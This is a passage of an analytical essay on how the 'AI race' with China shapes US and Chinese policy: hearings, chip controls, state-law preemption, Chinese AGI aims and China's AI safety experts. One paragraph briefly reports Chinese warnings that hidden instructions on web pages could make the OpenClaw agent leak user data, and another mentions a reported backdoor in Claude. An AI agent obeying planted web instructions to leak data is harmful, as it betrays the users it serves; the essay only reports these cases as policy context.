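In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Its witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark argued for both chip controls and government testing of powerful models. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, spoke about the dangers of uncontrolled AI as well as those of China.

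On the same day, Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to keep Chinese models such as DeepSeek out of federal agencies. They must have drafted it before hearing the testimony. Committees often choose witnesses to build support for plans they already have, so hearings are better evidence of what members want the public to hear than of what changed their minds.

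In April 2026 the same committee held a hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". One of its subjects was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Yusuf Mahmood, who has written for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-allied think tank, described how DeepSeek had used external data to improve one of its models.

Kyle Chan of Brookings questioned part of the race argument's premise in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.* (2026), saying that China's policymakers care more about using AI than about reaching AGI. He said China was simultaneously racing to make models efficient, get people to adopt them, and put them into robots and other machines. He noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If computing power and a race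 to AGI were all that mattered, he said, the United States would have the decisive advantage.

Chan agreed that distillation was serious and that the government should prevent it, but he said it did not fully explain China's progress. Chinese laboratories had also produced real innovations, which American researchers recognised. He called chip controls "only partial solutions", since they also push China to make its own chips. He advised keeping the controls but putting most of the government's effort into strengthening American AI.

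Chan did not reject competition altogether. He gave his recommendations under the heading "How America Can Win in AI". The heading could be discourse mirroring, or he may have meant it.

His advice to shift attention away from chip controls had no obvious effect on the Senate Banking Committee, which held its own hearing two months later. Republican Jim Banks told the committee that no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China in AI, according to Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026). Tim Scott, the chairman, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, raised concerns about China's access to American technology. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, said policymakers should be "very worried" about advanced chips reaching China. He endorsed three bills from members of both parties that would tighten chip controls,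 according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026).

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that companies had borrowed so heavily to build data centres that a downturn in AI could hurt pensions, jobs and access to credit. Several Republican senators were more worried that restricting American companies too aggressively would help their Chinese competitors. The Washington Sun reported that in early December 2026 Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill.

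### How one race supports opposite policies

Politicians have used the race to argue for policies that conflict with each other.

| Policy | Some who invoked the race for it | What winning appears to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China | Brian Mast, Gregory Meeks | Having more capable AI than China |
| Sell American chips and models abroad | Brad Smith, the Trump administration | The world runs on American technology |
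| Limit Chinese models in the United States | Republican chairs of two House committees | America runs on American technology |
| Reduce or override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Either |
| Burn more coal and speed up permits | Andy Barr, Brett Guthrie | Either |

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what winning means. An official who thinks the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest has good reason to keep chips from China, because even a few months' delay could decide the outcome. If she instead thinks the winner will be the country whose technology the world uses, a ban on sales seems to help Chinese suppliers. Smith told the 2025 hearing that the "number one factor" was whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. Su warned that countries that could not easily get American technology would take whatever was available, including China's.

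The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mostly took the second view. Roll Call quotes its claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The administration therefore wanted other countries to depend on American technology, and planned a programme to export complete packages of chips, models and software to friendly ones. It also wanted faster construction of data centres and less "bureaucratic red tape". But the plan still aimed to deny some American technology to China, and called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and ways to check where exported chips end up.

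This left open how much to sell to China itself. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official, described the disagreement to Roll Call as a choice between preventing China from developing technologies and getting it to depend on American ones. Some Biden officials had faced the same choice in 2021 and decided that keeping China dependent was not enough.

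Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that the administration was "ceding our advantages in the AI race" and bargaining with export controls in trade talks. Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, had introduced a bill in December to give Congress more oversight of chip sales, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). In March 2026 the committee approved a bill requiring certain chips to include a mechanism that verifies their location.

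Both sides of the chip dispute can use Chan's testimony. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, but by 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 percent. Advocates of sales can blame the controls for creating those competitors. Their opponents can reply that China had been trying to build a chip industry for decades, so it would have used American chips only until it had its own. We can't tell which side is right from the market shares alone, because nobody knows how quickly Chinese suppliers would have grown without the controls.

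In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees issued a report on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users, called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

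Chan had told the House China committee in April that Airbnb's customer service relied heavily on an Alibaba model, and that free Chinese models were popular because most of the best American ones were closed. The chairs may have learned from such testimony, but the Airbnb example had already been in the news for months.

The chairs' report and the Action Plan set the same goal for the race but lead to different kinds of policy. The administration wants to remove obstacles for American companies so that American technology is adopted abroad. The chairs want to restrict what some of those companies can use, to keep Chinese technology from being adopted in the United States. Senator Josh Hawley had already gone further in 2025 with a bill to separate American AI development from China's, which the January edition of Steptoe's tracker (2026) lists under restrictions on developers.

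Beliefs about the finish line do not explain every disagreement. Cruz and Cantwell both wanted the world to adopt American AI, and both had urged Biden not to adopt his worldwide chip rule. They disagreed about whether standards and testing slow companies down or help them sell. Mast's case for racing does not seem to depend on a finish line, and it would leave a government no point at which it could safely stop. In June 2026 he argued that even a six-day lead matters, because a country whose model finds weaknesses in software first can repair them before its rival exploits them.

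### Did the argument choose the policy?

Many politicians appear to have used the race to argue for things they already wanted. Barr, who represents Kentucky, a coal-mining state, warned that America was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building coal-fired power plants. Guthrie, also from Kentucky, invoked the race while promoting a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real, but that people use the story of a race to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits.

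Republican criticism of chip sales to China is harder to dismiss as a justification for existing preferences. Mast and Banks pressed for tighter controls even though they belong to the president's party and supporting his policy would have been easier politically. This suggests that they believe the race argument and that it affects what they do. But both men are hawkish on China in general, and might have opposed the sales even if they had never heard AI described as a race.

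The campaign against state AI laws is a better test of the race argument, because supporters of the campaign used the argument openly and Congress had to vote. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state rules could hinder American competitiveness and undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. In May, two weeks after Cruz's hearing, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the moratorium the United States would lose the race to China.

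In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, even though Republicans controlled the chamber. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort with Cantwell. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, and at the 2023 hearing she had pressed Altman about an OpenAI research project that imitated the country singer Garth Brooks. Many senators who wanted to beat China evidently either did not think it required giving up their states' laws or cared more about something else.

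The race argument achieved more in the White House, where its proponents had fewer people to persuade. The Action Plan directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when distributing some federal money. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal those laws, however, and Trump had favoured deregulation since his first week back in office, when he replaced Biden's order on AI safety with one on "global AI dominance". An election had put people who already held the view in a position to act on it, as an earlier one had with the Biden officials who wrote the chip controls.

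In May 2026, Trump postponed an order on AI, saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order, which asked companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before releasing them, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). The race argument may have only delayed the order, or it may also have weakened it. Comparing the two drafts could show whether the order became weaker.

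Officials have also used America's lead to justify talking to China. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would agree on some kind of AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The following month he said AI's "biggest risk" was China getting ahead. An official can therefore believe in the race and still support talks, though he may see them as a reward for winning.

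Congress has passed at least one law meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. The *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* from ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies relations with China, says the defence act for 2026 "legislates speed" by shortening the path from research to military use, including through alternative ways to test software. The same act requires risk-based testing standards for AI in the intelligence agencies and more reporting on autonomous weapons. Lawmakers who wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster than their rivals were also willing to demand more information about it.

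The race argument's appeal to voters is less clear. In a RAND survey in spring 2025, 37 percent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical". Dan Cassino, a pollster interviewed by Roll Call, thought that talk of a race might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. But he noted that voters blamed data centres for higher energy prices, and were mostly rejecting a similar appeal to accept higher prices for the war with Iran.

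### The charge that the race serves to block regulation

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the fullest case against this use of the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". Instead of disputing that there is a race, he asks whether deregulation would make the country that tries it safer. He argues that this would require three things to be true:

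1. **A lead lasts.** If rivals catch up within months, a country has given up its protections for very little.
2. **Regulation slows companies down a lot.** If good rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, removing them gains little speed.
3. **The extra speed makes the country safer overall.** The benefit must outweigh the added danger from cyber attacks, biological weapons and uncontrolled AI.

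Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. On the second, he cites research finding that environmental rules had little effect on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged innovation. On the third, he argues that deregulation would remove safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help stop terrorists from making biological weapons. He concludes that the idea survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Amadori and colleagues quote a similar critique, with the added claim that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

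Supporters of light regulation have answers to each point. Mast's six-day example is a reply to the first, since a short lead may be enough to cause or prevent serious harm. People who expect AI to improve itself also think a small lead could grow. The two-percent figure concerns test scores, and strong models can score similarly even when one is considerably more useful. In 2026 a Commerce Department analysis put a leading DeepSeek model about eight months behind the best American ones, though the value of that lead depends on what counts as winning the race.

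On the second point, Cruz told his 2025 hearing that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that America's is now more than 50 percent larger. He also said European companies receive only 6 percent of global AI start-up funding. This is weak evidence about regulation, because Cruz himself attributed the gap to shale oil and gas as well as technology, and the two economies also differ in population growth and access to investment. Abiri's evidence about pollution rules may also be a poor guide to the cost of testing an AI model before release. Neither side has measured how much the rules Congress has considered would slow American laboratories.

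The two sides differ most on the third point. In 2023 Dario Amodei warned Congress of extraordinarily grave threats from AI within two to three years, but also said that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. On this reasoning, racing is dangerous but losing would be worse. This is a reason not to stop, but it does not rule out safety tests that take a few weeks. Some opponents of state laws also say they want rules, but in one national standard instead of fifty state ones. This answers Abiri only to the extent that they support a national standard with real requirements. OpenAI's proposal to the White House was for a voluntary partnership.

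Abiri shows convincingly that companies and officials use the race to argue against regulation, but it is harder to show that the race argument is why Congress has passed so little of it. At the 2023 hearing, Durbin said that legislation to protect children on social media had been waiting for attention for almost two decades, and that the Senate was designed to slow things down. Congress failed to regulate social media during years when few people thought regulation would hand China a victory, so it might have failed to regulate AI even if nobody had mentioned a race.

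## How do Chinese officials come to their views?

Chinese leaders settle their disagreements in closed meetings and rarely describe them afterwards, whereas American officials argue about AI at public hearings and many of them talk to reporters after they leave office. Outsiders can therefore learn what the Chinese government has announced about AI and which experts had a chance to influence it, but hardly ever what persuaded a particular leader.

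### What outsiders can see

Most of the evidence consists of texts that the Communist Party chose to publish. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans, and Xi Jinping gives speeches. The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders, holds study sessions where an expert lectures, and state media publish a summary. The Politburo held its first two sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. These texts are good evidence of public wording, and a plan with funding or deadlines is also evidence of a decision. But the Party removes any trace of argument before publication, so readers can't tell which officials disagreed or what changed their minds.

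State media mostly show how the Party wants others to see its policy. In July 2025, China released a global AI governance plan a few days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The Global Times (2025), a Party-run newspaper, complained that some Western outlets treated the Chinese plan as part of a contest with America, and quoted a Hungarian visitor on the need to cooperate.

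Officers and defence engineers write more freely in military journals. Scholars may speak more freely in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries who can report to their governments. But an officer's article is not the army's policy, and scholars at Track II meetings know that the Americans there may repeat their words in Washington.

### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

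In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. Two months later China's State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In a passage published by the Asia Society, Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

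The Chinese military took an interest too, because software that could plan a game of Go might also help a commander plan a battle. The American analyst Elsa Kania asked whether this interest would lead China's army to keep less human control over its weapons than America's does.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Jinghan Zeng, 2025) looks for the origins of this interest in 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. Ninety articles mentioned the United States, and the writers named it more often than all other countries combined. The earliest article, from 1988, already urged China to feel "some sense of urgency" about American progress in decision-making software.

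Few other such articles appeared until 2015. In late 2014 the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep America's military edge through new technology, and many Chinese writers concluded that AI would be central to it. AlphaGo followed, and then in 2016 the Obama White House released a report on the future of AI and a plan for AI research, which many Chinese strategists read as a sign that America was making AI a national strategy. Analysts abroad later noticed that China's 2017 plan resembled the American documents in both goals and details.

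The order of events and the resemblance both suggest that American successes and strategy papers helped to prompt the plan. But Zeng acknowledges that China had AI initiatives before 2016. Its leaders also wanted new sources of economic growth, which would have been a reason to fund AI without any foreign example. According to an analysis from Stanford's Hoover Institution, fear of Western superiority spurred the government's support for AI "to some extent", which seems about right. AlphaGo may have affected the plan's timing and scale more than its direction.

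The plan began what a history by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, calls the "Go-Go Era". Until early 2020, the central and local governments invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little.

The military articles have a bias that would be familiar in Washington. People who write about military AI usually favour it, and an officer who wants money for his speciality has a reason to stress how far ahead the Americans are. Two authors, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI hastily could cause "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but nearly everyone else in Zeng's sample wanted China to move faster. The sample also stops in 2022, around the time the US imposed chip controls and ChatGPT was released.

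The Chinese authors, however, mostly thought their country was behind and wanted to narrow the gap, whereas Americans worried about losing a lead. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University argued that armies late to adopt earlier advances, such as mechanisation, could still catch up, but that this might not be possible with AI: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". This resembles the American fear of a permanent lead, though Hu was writing in 2016 about software for commanders, not superintelligence.

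### Threat language for a domestic audience

The central government sets broad goals for AI, but provinces, cities and companies do much of the spending and have their own interests. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The message appeals to old anxieties about technological backwardness, and tension with other great powers makes it more believable.

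In a speech to the Politburo in October 2018, Xi called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to venture into uncharted areas of research. A mayor who heard this would have learned that AI projects were likely to please Beijing. She could have backed such projects without being persuaded that China was in danger, perhaps to win a promotion or a subsidy for a local factory.

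It is therefore risky to read such speeches as a record of what leaders fear. A leader who wanted AI mainly for economic growth might also use the language of security, because it makes officials and companies take a policy seriously. Still, Gregory Allen, in a report for CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank, concluded that Xi and other leaders do believe AI will be critical to future military and economic power, and the money they have committed since then supports this.

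The Party also sees AI as a threat at home. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng 2025) finds that ChatGPT's success made the Chinese fear both that they were losing ground to America and that the technology would weaken the Party's ideological control. The government responded by regulating generative AI. Politicians in Washington often use the Chinese threat to argue against regulation, but in Beijing, describing AI as a security matter has justified both more investment and more control.

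Zeng warned in 2021 that this approach could turn China's AI industry inward and damage it. American policy soon gave Chinese leaders another reason to turn inward.

### What the chip controls changed

China already wanted to make its own chips before the American restrictions. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the published version of his testimony to the House China committee, Chan (2026) argues that the first Trump administration's measures and Biden's controls "sent shockwaves through China's party-state system" and made self-sufficiency far more urgent.

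Chan compares China's chip effort to the Manhattan Project. The country's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the American controls, with a particular focus on semiconductors. Chinese foundries aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

The controls probably changed behaviour without changing many opinions about AI. Before they came in, a Chinese laboratory that bought Chinese chips accepted worse performance for the sake of a national goal, and most laboratories bought from Nvidia. Afterwards, laboratories could no longer rely on American supplies, so buying Huawei's chips made sense even to managers with no interest in self-reliance. Officials who had wanted to keep buying abroad also lost their best argument, that foreign chips were better and would remain available.

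On the Brookings podcast, Edelman wondered whether American restrictions and statements had pushed a nationalist camp in Beijing "to ascendance in a way that wouldn't otherwise be true". He said Xi would have talked about domestic chips anyway, but might not have found enough support at home for such a costly programme. He added that we may never know. To find out, a historian would need to see how ministries argued over the chip budget before and after October 2022.

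China has also begun to use export controls on AI. In October 2026 Concordia AI judged in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the new controls would not end the practice of releasing models for anyone to download.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

Chan told Congress that he thinks Chinese leaders care more about putting AI to use than about reaching AGI first. If they believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, they would have the same reason to race as the Americans who hold that view.

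The main national programme, "AI Plus", fits his description. The government introduced it in its annual work report in 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council published detailed guidance with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The programme covers science, industry, consumption, public administration and international cooperation. Kong and Li (2026), in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, report that the Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, made AI Plus part of national planning. They describe a shift from treating AI as support for the digital economy to treating it as a main driver of modernisation. Robots are another priority, and a target for investment by a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

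Johnson (2025) disagrees. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, he argues that the Party wants both AGI and diffusion and expects each to help the other. In his account, putting AI into factories brings growth and public support, while frontier research gives China advanced systems that foreigners cannot cut off.

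His best evidence comes from cities and research institutes, and it clearly shows that some parts of the Chinese state are paying for AGI research. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including shared computing power and funding for algorithm research. Shanghai issued its own AGI programme in April 2025.

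Johnson's reading of the national documents is less convincing. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", and he concludes from this that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. But the contrast with industry-specific models suggests that the ministry meant general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots. The Chinese word *tongyong* means both "general-purpose" and the "general" in AGI, so such passages are easy to misread as references to AGI. Johnson also acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and he calls the April 2025 study session only a "tacit endorsement".

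Chinese company leaders are more explicit about AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have also discussed AGI in public. They may well mean it, but they also compete for investors and talented researchers, as American executives do, and they do not set national policy. Chan agrees that some companies talk this way but thinks neither the industry as a whole nor the government shares their focus on AGI.

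The Chinese government could still change course, even if Chan is right. He attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on visits to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, also describes an industry adapting to limited computing power. China may emphasize adoption because it lacks the resources for a race to the frontier. If Chinese factories come to produce enough advanced chips, the country's leaders could decide to use them to expand frontier AI development.

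How the government allocates chips would be a better test of its intentions than its vocabulary. If it were racing to build superintelligence, it would have good reason to reserve the best chips for a few laboratories and keep their work secret. Chinese companies have instead released many of their strongest models for anyone to download, and officials want the models used as widely as possible. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to win a lasting monopoly on superintelligence, though a secret military project could exist alongside the open releases.

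China funds AGI research as one part of a broad effort to lead in AI, but none of the documents Johnson cites shows that its leaders expect a decisive strategic advantage from developing AGI first. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in his title.

### How warnings about AI reach the leadership

The April 2025 study session combined the language of competition and restraint. Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The published summary also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

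Chinese officials have long paired development with *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. The pairing lets them emphasise either development or *anquan* as it suits them. In 2023, for instance, regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI and gave development equal emphasis, because the leadership wanted growth after the Covid lockdowns. *Anquan* can also cover very different dangers, from an uncontrollable machine to a chatbot that criticises the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

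Concern about catastrophe came from a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to trace how it spread. They focus on four people:

- **Andrew Yao**, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field. Xi has praised his work in a public letter. In 2024 he told a Shanghai conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
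- **Xue Lan**, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. He chaired a science ministry committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021.
- **Fu Ying**, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks for years.
- **Zeng Yi**, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee for AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction.

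Chinese AI experts form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network whose members share a view of a problem and bring it into government. Chinese academics often advise senior leaders directly, and Tsinghua University has especially close ties to them. The network also includes Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that brings Chinese and foreign experts together and publishes a newsletter on AI safety in China.

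Foreign recognition helped these experts at home. In 2023 several Chinese scientists signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That November Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments announced institutes to test AI models for dangers. Chinese scholars soon wanted an institute of their own, and in 2024 groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, placing it alongside public safety issues such as pandemics and cyber security. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions, debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

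Singer and colleagues think the group "may be influencing the thinking of China's leadership", and cite the April 2025 session as evidence. The session came just over two months after the association's launch, and its call for risk warnings resembles a proposal for "early warning thresholds" in a document from the launch. But the Party also uses monitoring and warning systems for other hazards, and the lecturer at the session, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was not one of the four. DeepSeek's success a few months earlier had also given leaders a reason to study the promise and dangers of AI.

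One phrase can be traced more clearly, from an expert committee to a speech by the president. The norms that Xue's committee published in 2021 called for AI to remain always under human control. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre at Tsinghua, reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control". He devoted one of the four main parts of the speech to safety. His use of the phrase doesn't tell us whether he believes that AI could escape control, since it had also become a standard part of Chinese diplomacy by then.

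Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical of the experts' influence. It says that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely, but that much of the debate seems to have little effect on policy, and that the main regulator has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules.

### What has changed in the rules

China's AI rules give the sceptics some support. China regulates AI heavily in some respects, but its binding requirements have mostly concerned the content AI produces for the public.

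| Measure | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Human control, among other principles | Guidance |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Security assessments, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content | Binding |
| Industry safety commitments | Promises by 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Many risks, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control and lost jobs | Not binding |
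| Cybersecurity Law amendment, 2025 | A general clause on AI | Binding, but with no new duties |

The framework may matter more than its status suggests. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful AI regulator, guided the work, and one of the two bodies that published it writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Its ideas could therefore later appear in standards or regulations. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that this standards body has since set up an AI safety working group, and that a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its tests.

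Progress on a comprehensive AI law has been slower. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the clause that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law. Legal scholars have raised extreme risks in their proposals for a comprehensive law. In October 2026 the newsletter was still discussing experts' drafts.

Some state advisers do not regard loss of control as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control, but ranked the danger medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Scientists such as Yao have persuaded these advisers that the problem exists, but not that it should be a top priority. The regulator drew attention to loss of control in September 2026, the same month that version 3.0 of the framework came out.

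Chinese agencies have reacted faster to dangers they could already see. In early 2026 many people in China began using OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's computer. In March the national cyber security emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a reference to the software's nickname, and posts about it drew more than a million views on one social network. Known security flaws in a popular product were enough to interest these officials in AI agents, without a theory of superintelligence.

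### Sincere concern or diplomatic advantage?

China benefits from talking about AI safety abroad because doing so makes it look responsible, appeals to countries that resent American dominance, and might slow the United States, the leader in AI, more than China. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, reads China's 2025 global governance plan as an attempt to use soft power to make its state-led approach respectable and help it shape the rules. Emmie Hine, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, thinks China's cooperative language probably mixes real ideology with diplomatic strategy.

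The Chinese safety association seems aimed mainly at foreigners. In mid-2025 its website existed only in English, and it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. It did not test Chinese models, although some of its member institutions did. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

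They conclude, however, that the people who run the association appear sincerely worried. Yao's warnings carry some professional risk in a country whose leaders want rapid progress, and he and Xue began making them before the association existed. The government can therefore support sincere experts for reasons of its own. For example, a foreign ministry official who sends a scientist worried about extinction to a summit may care mostly about China's image.

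National interest may also affect which dangers the experts stress. In an article about the association's launch, Fu disputed a warning by Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI scientist, about releasing powerful models for anyone to download. She accepted that such models might be easier to misuse but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Her argument may be sound, and many Western developers agree with it. But China is the leading producer of these models, and the argument also helps defend a strategy that has won Chinese companies users around the world.

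The best evidence of sincerity would be measures that require China to give something up and bring it no credit abroad. The Politburo's warning in April 2025 required no sacrifice, but its main audience was Chinese officials, so it is better evidence than a speech at a foreign summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports one such speech, at Davos that January, in which Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned foreign executives and politicians against unrestrained AI competition. A rule that delayed a Chinese company's best model until it passed tests for catastrophic misuse would be stronger evidence than either. China already checks models for political content before release, so it has the administrative means to enforce such a rule.

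The timing of the 2026 framework shows how hard it can be to infer a motive. The standards body had issued the first two versions in September 2024 and September 2025, so the third was due anyway. But the body published it shortly before Xi met Trump, with whom he had agreed in May to open an official dialogue on AI, so it could also look like a gesture to the Americans.

### How American words sound in Beijing

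American rhetoric reaches Chinese officials alongside American sanctions, so their effects are hard to separate. The 2025 AI Action Plan opened by declaring that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners*, 2025). An analysis in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that China's image of itself as a champion of cooperation formed in direct opposition to this rhetoric and to American export controls.

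Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* argues that race language makes cooperation look like a concession. Officials who think in these terms may also interpret a rival's precautions as hostile moves. For example, if a Chinese adviser proposes that laboratories share information about accidents with American ones, a colleague can reply that the Americans have just announced their intention to dominate and would use the information to get further ahead. Xiao runs dialogues with Americans, so she has a professional interest in better relations, but she is also well placed to hear such objections.

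By this reasoning, the opening line of the Action Plan should have weakened Chinese advocates of safety rules. It may have done so in private, but in public they continued to gain ground. Within days, Premier Li Qiang spoke about balancing development and safety at the World AI Conference, which held its first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Framework 2.0 and the change to the Cybersecurity Law followed that autumn. China still lacks binding rules on catastrophic risks, but the government had begun to favour growth over tighter regulation in 2023, two years before the Action Plan.

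American talk of dominance might have helped the safety experts in one respect. It gave Beijing a chance to present itself as the more responsible power, and for that it needed people whom foreign scientists trusted. This would explain why safety became more prominent in Chinese diplomacy while the rules at home changed slowly. But the experts might have achieved more with a friendlier government in Washington.

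Actions probably shape Chinese officials' views more than slogans do. Xiao advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to moderate their language. She describes a cycle in which American officials restricted Chinese robots and considered security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. A Chinese official who ignored speeches could still conclude from the American measures that America was trying to hold China back.

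American examples can also encourage restraint. The military authors Zeng discusses studied American ideas and policies as well as weapons, and he suggests that safer American practices could spread to China in the same way. The Chinese safety association is a civilian example, since its founders were responding to the British and American institutes. By the time it launched at the Paris summit, however, American policy had changed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and four months later the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the American institute's name.

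## What has moved American officials toward restraint?

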